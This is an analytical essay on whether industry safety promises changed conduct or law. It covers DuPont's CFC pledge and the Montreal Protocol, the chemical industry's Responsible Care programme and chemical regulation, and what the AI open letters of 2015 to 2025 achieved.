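DuPont's handling of substitutes is harder to defend. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, and it published their findings in 1980. Eugene Linden writes that DuPont had spent $15 million on this research and all but halted it soon after Reagan's election, because no further regulation was in sight. (Falkner, whose explanation comes later, puts the spending at $70 million, but a DuPont spokeswoman also put it at $15 million in 1987.) Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never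 hope to compete because they were more expensive". They couldn't compete, but that was partly because DuPont had been lobbying against the rules that would have made CFCs scarce. If DuPont had seriously expected to stop making CFCs one day, it would have had a good reason to keep the research going.

### What DuPont supported in 1986

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was still unknown.

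According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's Joseph Steed, an environmental manager in the CFC division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, began reviewing the evidence in June 1986. World CFC production was growing again by several per cent a year, as demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam replaced the lost demand for spray cans. In almost every scenario they tried, continued growth caused significant ozone loss. They concluded that production shouldn't rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

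That September, officials, scientists and industry representatives met at Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss possible controls. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) was organising the treaty talks. According to its *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, argued that companies would be better off investing in substitutes now than being unprepared for limits later. Participants also discussed how higher prices could help bring substitutes to market. DuPont let the Alliance announce its change of policy first, then sent out its own position statement two weeks after the meeting.

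DuPont concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs". It supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty in which countries agreed to cooperate on ozone research but not to restrict any chemical. It asked the EPA to work out policy with an advisory committee of producers, users, environmental groups and government agencies. It wanted any further American rules to be consistent with international agreements. DuPont said companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if they had the incentives.

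Judging by the internal review, DuPont used "limit" to mean something close to a freeze. It did not support a cut in emissions or a phase-out. It named no ceiling, deadline or penalty, and it didn't offer to reduce its own production. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and thought settling the main scientific questions "could take decades".

Under the EPA's models at the time, the freeze DuPont supported would have achieved most of the benefit of a much stricter rule. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers on the ozone layer, contains draft EPA testimony from May 1987 with preliminary estimates. If CFC use grew by 2.5% a year, Americans then alive or born by 2075 would get 105 million extra skin cancers. A global freeze would prevent 92 million of them, and halving production would prevent 97 million. The models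 turned out to be too optimistic about the ozone layer, but DuPont couldn't have known that in 1986.

### A treaty stricter than the statement

In November 1986, the American government's negotiating aims were to freeze emissions soon and then cut them by as much as 95%. DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". The EPA pressed for a phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

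The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise. According to a later summary by the Clinton White House, governments agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve them by 1998, with an extra ten years for developing countries. They also agreed to review the science regularly and adjust the limits.

DuPont on the whole supported this treaty, as histories tend to say. But when governments adopted it, a DuPont spokeswoman said that treaty-imposed cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The Alliance was also still warning about costs, and estimated that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion by 2000. The EPA's preliminary figure for freezing the two main CFCs, over a slightly longer period, was about $200 million.

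Maxwell and Briscoe's account helps explain this lukewarm support. DuPont preferred a watered-down international treaty to a stricter American law, and it backed the treaty only after American officials had made sure that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

### Twenty days in March 1988

Early in 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its old promise. Heckert, by then chairman, replied on 4 March that the company stood by its commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that nobody had been able to measure how much CFCs contributed to any observed change in ozone.

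On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. The average loss was between 1.7% and 3%, rising to 6% in winter, which was more than the models had predicted. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report came out, McFarland and Steed recommended that DuPont cut back production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week.

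On 24 March, DuPont announced its new goal of phasing out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) reports the company's calculation that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal limits, even if countries met them in half the time. DuPont gave no date at first, but later that year it said it would finish by about 2000.

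DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had affected the decision. (When they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.) The letter can't have been enough to change the company's mind, since the company refused at first. But it had led Heckert to repeat the promise in writing and say what evidence was missing. When much of that evidence arrived 11 days later, refusing again would have been very awkward.

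For most of the time it stood, DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs served to protect the company's reputation. Making it in 1975 cost nothing, and it helped DuPont argue that rules could wait because a responsible manufacturer would stop voluntarily. Some executives may well have meant it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that when Britain stopped funding its Antarctic ozone scientists in 1985, the American chemical industry's association paid for the work instead. An industry that only wanted to avoid bad news would be unlikely to do that. But the promise set no test for when DuPont had to stop and named no one else to judge, so the company decided for itself, and for 13 years it decided that the time hadn't come.

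DuPont's vague wording did not protect it forever, because the senators could still hold the company to the general meaning of what it had said.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported limits because it expected to profit from substitutes and feared a domestic law. By the 1980s CFCs were a poor business. Too many factories were making them, and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen in more than a decade. Substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so the few large companies able to make them could expect better margins.

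CFC makers had trouble finding buyers for substitutes. DuPont told an EPA expert panel in 1987 that it could sell HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, for between $2 and $4 a pound. The CFC it would replace cost about 70 cents. No refrigerator maker would pay the difference while competitors could still buy the cheaper chemical. If a rule made everyone switch, the difference would hardly matter, because it would add at most $6.60 to the cost of a machine that held two pounds of refrigerant. The panel concluded that the lack of a market was delaying substitutes, and that only worldwide regulation would create one. Such a rule would also raise rivals' costs, because small producers that couldn't master the new chemistry would lose out.

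The chemical companies spent years attacking the ozone theory, which makes it hard to believe the sceptics, mentioned by Andersen and colleagues, who claimed that the companies invented it to sell replacements. A milder suggestion is that DuPont changed sides because its CFC patents had expired, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

The threat of an American law explains why DuPont began to support limits in 1986 better than the hope of profit does. DuPont let its research on substitutes lapse when the threat disappeared and revived it in 1986, when the threat had returned. The hope of profit helps to explain why DuPont could accept limits, but not the timing, because CFCs had been a weak business since the 1970s and the company had known about the substitutes for nearly as long.

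Peter Haas gives scientists a larger role. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, he argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded both the American government and DuPont, and so affected the timing and strictness of the rules everywhere. He calls the network an epistemic community, meaning a group of experts who understand a problem in the same way and want similar policies. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Rowland, Molina and Benedick among its members.

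This explanation fits March 1988 very well. DuPont's factories, patents and customers were the same when Heckert wrote his letter as when the company announced the phase-out, and the obvious change in between was a new scientific report. The explanation fits 1986 less well, because the cause of the ozone hole was still unknown and DuPont itself stressed the uncertainty, though the growth in production did give Steed and McFarland a scientific reason to recommend a limit. The network's influence is also hard to separate from the threat of a law, because the network included officials who were pushing for controls, and DuPont's managers could have listened to them for their arguments or for their power.

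In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Robert Falkner argues that companies had "technological power" because they decided which substitutes to develop and how fast, which shaped what governments believed was possible. Falkner points out that the 1988 report did not require DuPont to do anything. It wasn't conclusive about the cause of the losses, and most of the industries that used CFCs continued to defend the Montreal limits after it appeared. DuPont went further because it could see where the science and the rules were heading, and it wanted a say in how the phase-out happened. Its external affairs chief was also warning colleagues that another producer might withdraw first and get the credit.

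Benedick is more confident about the science, and writes that the link between CFCs and the Antarctic ozone hole was proven in March 1988. The two views can be reconciled, because the evidence was stronger for Antarctica than for the newly discovered losses further north. Either way, Falkner shows that DuPont had a choice, and a fairly cheap one, since CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue. But DuPont's control of technology hadn't changed in those three weeks, so it can't explain the timing.

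Falkner's explanation is most useful for the years after 1988. Electronics companies had called CFC solvents essential, but then found other ways to clean circuit boards or stopped needing to clean them. That made it much easier for governments to tighten the treaty. Refrigeration companies waited for the chemical makers to supply a replacement, and governments gave them more time.

**European producers** had access to the same science as DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe say that they also had the same long-term economic interests, and the larger ones could develop substitutes too. Yet they suspected that a secret technical breakthrough had led DuPont to change sides, and they would accept a limit only if it left room for growth. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Andersen and colleagues report that Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries remained obstructive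 even after the signing.

The most important difference was probably political. American companies faced a regulator that wanted to get rid of CFCs, while the British and French governments sided with their producers. A similar threat appeared in Germany in December 1988, when a parliamentary commission called for a 95% reduction, and Hoechst, the leading producer there, responded by endorsing an eventual phase-out. The following April it set itself a deadline of 1995, earlier than DuPont's, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop producing CFCs.

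European makers had more to lose from limits because they still had their spray-can business in 1986. Hoechst got only about 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs and was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals anyway. Still, the threat of a domestic law explains more of the timing than anything else, especially in 1986. The scientific report better explains the timing in March 1988, though it worked partly by convincing DuPont that stricter rules were coming.

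### How much did the 1986 statement help?

DuPont's statement served its own interests, and it probably also made the treaty stronger. Maxwell and Briscoe call the company's decision to support international regulation the critical moment in the controversy. That may overstate its importance a little, because the treaty talks had begun before DuPont changed its position, and the American government's aims two months later went too far beyond the statement to have come from it.

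The main effect of DuPont's concession was to divide the industry, because the world's largest CFC producer now accepted that limits were sensible and that substitutes were about five years away. Benedick recalls that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought strong international controls were possible. Without the concession, governments might well have agreed on a weaker limit, closer to the one European producers wanted, or taken longer to agree.

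DuPont's later conduct suggests that its support for limits depended on how ready its substitutes were. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such predictions. That June, governments revised the treaty to end CFC production by 2000. In 1991, with its substitutes further along, DuPont encouraged the EPA to go faster. In 1992 governments brought the deadline for most CFCs forward to 1996, and DuPont planned to stop in 1994. The American government then asked it to continue for another year, because car makers worried about supplies for the air conditioners in cars already on the road.

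DuPont fought hardest for a group of substitutes called HCFCs, which still damage the ozone layer but much less than CFCs do. It planned to replace up to 40% of future CFC demand with them. DuPont warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment, but Congress restricted HCFCs anyway. DuPont and Atochem had more success internationally, where HCFC producers won permission in 1992 to supply large air-conditioning systems until 2030.

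The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. The price of CFCs rose by 30% within a month of the first treaty limits in July 1989, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, but Congress taxed part of the windfall. Many customers also found they didn't need a similar chemical. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of former CFC uses switched to the chlorine-free HFCs. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and a further agreement covered them in 2016.

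The treaty became binding and lasted. Every member state of the United Nations had ratified it by 2009, and its trade restrictions put pressure on countries that stayed out. By 2017 it had ended 99% of the production of the chemicals it controlled. Andersen and colleagues expect the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere to return to its pre-1980 level around mid-century.

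## Did chemical-industry groups' safety promises change conduct or law?

In 1988, the year DuPont decided to stop making CFCs, the trade association of American chemical companies promised that its members would run safer plants, pollute less and listen to their neighbours. The programme, called Responsible Care, is one of the few promises by a technology's builders that researchers have compared with data on what the companies did afterwards.

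The promise followed a disaster in December 1984, when a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, had a leak at its West Virginia pesticide plant the next year. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could lose the public's trust because of a careless competitor.

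### What members promised

Responsible Care started in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988. Its members ratified it in October 1989, and companies had to take part to stay in the association.

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals, and relations with neighbours. They specified what companies should organise but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this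 requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law, which restricts such penalties, was part of the reason. The American nuclear power industry's safety institute avoided this restriction by twice passing its own findings on a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

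### Did members pollute less?

The right-to-know act that Congress passed in 1986 made it possible to test the promise, because it requires factories to report their yearly releases of certain toxic chemicals whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

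Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted 246 of them by the size of spill that counts as an emergency under federal law. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported.

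Members polluted more than other companies in the same branches of the industry when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the whole period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before they made the promise.

When King and Lenox controlled for all differences between companies that didn't change over time, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it isn't very sensitive. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

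Companies also chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. A company that found it unusually hard to cut pollution might have joined for advice, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes its owner more likely to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

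The data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Since the plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, membership seems to have delayed progress by about four years.

That figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no average effect in most of its tests, but in several, members' air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. According to a footnote in the draft, before any correction, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year and non-members' by 2.6%. So the conclusion that membership did harm depends heavily on the correction. If a company under pressure in New Jersey spent its clean-up budget there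 and neglected Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to Responsible Care.

### Fewer accidents

The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Their slides on this research describe accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three.

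A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 15% of the same starting rate. The true effect could lie between the two estimates or outside them, but even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

A programme would probably prevent accidents but not pollution because an accident does more harm to the company. It can wreck the plant, injure the staff and lead to lawsuits, so a manager has good reason to use another member's advice on preventing one. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. The members had also created the programme because they feared another Bhopal, and King and Lenox argue that they were protecting their shared reputation, not clean air or water.

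### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes rely on outside pressure, including the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. He also cited a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

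Later studies don't show that the audits helped. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed once certification began, using data from 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant change in their likelihood or severity. The studies could have missed a modest benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

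The audits were also poorly suited to cutting pollution, because a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Auditors certified only that it had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress towards them.

According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. Without the same figures for non-members, we can't tell how much of the reduction is due to Responsible Care.

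### Why members might do worse

Companies with poor records have more to gain from a respected label than companies with good records, so they are especially likely to join. Once they join, activists and regulators may pay them less attention, which lets them relax their efforts. After an accident, members can also say they were following the industry's accepted practice.

Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' reputations better than it reduced their pollution. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members. Inspectors don't schedule these in response to accidents or complaints, so members' better accident record doesn't obviously explain the difference. The industry as a whole seems to have benefited too. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*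 found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began.

The pollution results could have more innocent explanations. Members might have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their releases more carefully. The programme might also have pressed non-members to improve, which would make members look worse by comparison. Only part of one code covers routine emissions, so the studies don't show whether members became better at transporting chemicals or dealing with their neighbours.

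Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association replied that it had already replaced the codes with a modern management system.

### Did the programme delay law?

The association adopted Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter regulation after Bhopal, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in an early draft of their certification study. Michael Givel, whom Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

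If the programme was meant to delay regulation, it mostly failed in its first years. The right-to-know act passed two years before the programme began, so the programme can't have delayed it. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, only a year after members ratified the codes. The amendments required the EPA to set standards for hazardous air pollutants based on the best-controlled plants in each category. They also required plants that handle very dangerous substances to plan for accidents, a direct response to disasters such as Bhopal.

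Federal and state rules continued to expand, covering 13% of what Responsible Care asked of members in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. The law might have grown even faster without the programme, or the programme might have made new rules easier to pass because large companies were already doing some of what the rules required.

The industry's promises are more likely to have delayed legislation in the debate over securing chemical plants. After the September 2001 attacks, senators proposed a law that would have made plants assess their weak points and consider switching to safer chemicals. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in 2002. The association opposed the bill and adopted its own security code, which was mandatory for members and included outside verification. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

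Congress didn't authorise federal security standards until 2006, and it barred the government from requiring any particular security measure, so officials couldn't make a plant switch to a safer chemical. By then the association had come to support federal standards. Its members were already paying for security, and a law would make their competitors pay too. The security code gave legislators a reason to wait, but the lobbying and disagreement over which agency should be in charge might have delayed the bill even without the code. The law expired in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it.

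### A treaty the industry wanted

The same association publicly supported two important binding rules. In each case it stood to gain something that a voluntary promise couldn't provide.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans countries from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It also affects ordinary companies, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Companies that handle such chemicals above certain amounts must declare them and let international inspectors in.

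The association had advised the treaty's negotiators for years and supported ratification, although its member companies would face inspections. From 2000, countries in the treaty could no longer trade thiodiglycol and similar chemicals with countries outside it. If the United States had not joined, American companies would have lost customers to European and Japanese competitors. Ratification also helped the industry distance itself from poison gas.

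In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The association may well have changed a few of those votes. Opponents had argued that the inspections would burden American businesses and expose their trade secrets, and that was harder to argue when the businesses concerned wanted the treaty. But the association's support wasn't why the treaty existed, and the Clinton administration was pushing hard for ratification anyway.

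The treaty gave the public a ban that inspectors can check and that American law backs with criminal penalties. It contributed less to the destruction of America's own chemical weapons, since Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of them. Congress weakened the inspections somewhat. The 1998 law that put the treaty into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

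### One national standard

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over chemicals in general, but the agency found that power very hard to use. The law allowed tens of thousands of existing chemicals to stay on the market without review. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with the risk. In 1991 a court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban, largely because the EPA hadn't shown that the ban met this requirement.

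States began imposing their own restrictions on chemicals, so manufacturers faced rules that varied by state. Bills to strengthen the federal law failed for years without the industry's support. In 2013 Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had sponsored several of them, agreed on a compromise with a Republican colleague, and the association endorsed it. In 2016 a much-revised version passed the House 403 to 12 and the Senate without a recorded vote.

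The industry gained preemption, which has since become a central issue in American AI bills. When the EPA starts to evaluate a high-priority chemical, states generally can't introduce new restrictions on the uses it is studying until it finishes or misses its deadline. Once it has restricted the chemical or found it safe, its decision overrides most state restrictions on those uses. Older state restrictions stay in force, and states can still act on chemicals that the EPA hasn't taken up. Companies could also hope that a more credible federal law would restore public confidence in their products.

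The public gained a much stronger regulator. The EPA must now review existing chemicals against deadlines, judge their risks without considering cost, and decide on each new chemical before anyone can sell it. Maria Doa, who used to lead chemical safety reviews at the agency, said the reform changed the law from "largely ineffective" to one with a clear direction, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Republicans Want to Make It Easier for Companies to Use New Chemicals*. *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby*, by the campaign group Clean Water Action, credits the law with bans on the solvents trichloroethylene and methylene chloride.

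The industry's support probably made a difference, because similar efforts had repeatedly failed without it. It also weakened states' power to protect people when the federal government was slow or lenient.

### What the industry wants now

The American Chemistry Council still supports the 2016 law but wants Congress to change it, under the slogan "Improve, not reopen" (*The Foundation Is Set*, 2026). It complains that more than 444 new chemicals are waiting for EPA review, about 92% of them past the 90-day legal deadline. Some EPA officials have already made changes the council likes, but it wants them in the law so that a later administration can't reverse them.

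The slogan is hard to reconcile with some of the bills the association has welcomed. A House draft from January 2026 would change the criteria for when the EPA can regulate new and existing chemicals (Bloomberg Government, *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law*, 2026). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell described the draft's changes to many key sections as "sweeping". A narrower Senate draft, which the association also praised, deals mainly with new chemicals and the fees companies pay for reviews.

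A third bill would stop the EPA from assuming that companies break other federal laws, such as workplace-safety rules. This could change the result of a review, because a solvent looks much less dangerous if the agency has to assume that every employer provides the required protective equipment.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that the House draft would "significantly weaken" the law (Pallone, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

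The association's position doesn't prove that its support in 2016 was insincere. The backlog is real, and its members pay fees that cover about a quarter of the programme's cost. But it already has preemption, and some of the changes it now supports would weaken the federal rules. If Congress passed them without restoring the states' powers, the industry would keep what it gained in the 2016 bargain, while the public would lose part of what it got in return.

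As the midterm elections approached, Congress put off the changes and extended the EPA's power to collect fees until 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson (2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both houses. Aidala wrote in November that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but probably wouldn't make more substantive changes (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

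## What did the AI open letters of 2015 to 2025 change?

Between 2015 and 2025, AI researchers, executives and employees signed at least seven prominent statements of concern about their technology. The Future of Life Institute organised or hosted five of them, so the seven weren't all independent warnings. Only two of the seven asked mainly for a ban that governments would have to enforce.

| Statement | Main request | Who signed |
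|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | AI researchers and company founders |
| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | AI and robotics researchers, then many others |
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Voluntary good conduct by researchers and companies | Researchers, entrepreneurs and organisations |
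| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | Academics, technologists and the public |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | Heads of AI companies and senior researchers |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Freedom for staff to raise concerns about risk | Current and former AI company employees |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public are satisfied | Researchers, celebrities and the public |

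### Letters that asked for no law

More than 70 scientists had signed the research letter by 11 January 2015, including all three co-founders of DeepMind and a research director at Microsoft, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival. The total later passed 8,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

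Within days of the letter, Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced a $10 million donation for research grants on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Musk had also attended the conference that led to the letter, so he might have given the money anyway. No policy changed, but the signers hadn't asked for a new one.

Two years later the institute held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. The AI meeting produced 23 principles, which thousands of people and organisations have signed. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the organisers repeated the worst feature of the 1975 conference by letting a technology's builders decide what the public should worry about. It also finds many of the principles too vague to apply. One, for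 example, calls for "constructive and healthy" exchanges between researchers and policymakers without explaining what would make an exchange healthy.

The AI principles were also unenforceable. The 1975 recommendations had force because a funder could withhold grants, but nobody had similar power over the companies and researchers who signed the AI principles.

Defenders can reply that the principles were meant to set an agenda, not to bind anyone. The principles had some success at this. Blue and Hogan accept that they helped set the agenda for later statements of AI ethics, and California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them in 2018, though it carried no penalties. But Blue and Hogan also object to the agenda, because they think it drew attention to speculative disasters and away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Setting an agenda is also a low standard,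 since almost any statement with enough famous signers will get some attention.

### Eleven years of talks about autonomous weapons

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), researchers warned of an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power built them, they would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the letter, according to Stop Killer Robots.

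Most of the researchers who signed the letter gave up little, because they had no interest in building AI weapons anyway. They said they didn't want others to tarnish their field by building such weapons, which could provoke a public backlash against AI. They were partly protecting their reputation, but the letter was more than reputational cover, because they asked for a binding ban and offered no milder alternative. The chemical industry had a similar reason for supporting the treaty against chemical weapons, and the researchers cited such treaties as precedents.

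Governments had already met in Geneva that April for United Nations talks on these weapons, so the letter can't have started the talks. Toby Walsh, one of the letter's organisers, said the aim was to "help move the UN talks along", according to Communications of the ACM (2015).

Talks on AI weapons moved slowly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a few can block a decision. In October 2026 a Peruvian ambassador proposed that the members negotiate a treaty and finish a draft by 2028. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) saw signs of broad support for controls, including a UN resolution that 163 countries had just voted for.

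On 21 November the members agreed only that a group of government experts would draft rules in 2027 and 2028. Countries will decide afterwards whether the rules should be binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it fell short of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

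On the five-step scale, the result is still agenda change more than 11 years after the letter. The researchers may have made the danger more credible, but the Red Cross, the campaigners and a group of seven countries also pushed for a treaty, and it's hard to separate their effects. As with the nuclear physicists' warnings, the main obstacle is that military powers don't want to hold back alone.

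### A pause that few signers expected

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter whose signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every important developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, outside audits and liability for harm.

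The signers quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit their growth. They answered, "That point is now." American senators had similarly held DuPont to its old promise about CFCs, though OpenAI had promised less.

Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The organisers list 31,810 signatures. The request was narrower than it may have sounded. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that it left alone most AI research and every product already on the market. In a newsletter that week, the Future of Life Institute (2023)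 discussed why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition were still relevant, although neither had stopped the use of the atomic bomb.

No pause happened, but many of the signers had never expected one. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early signers connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

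Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. They mostly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies some cover for being cautious.

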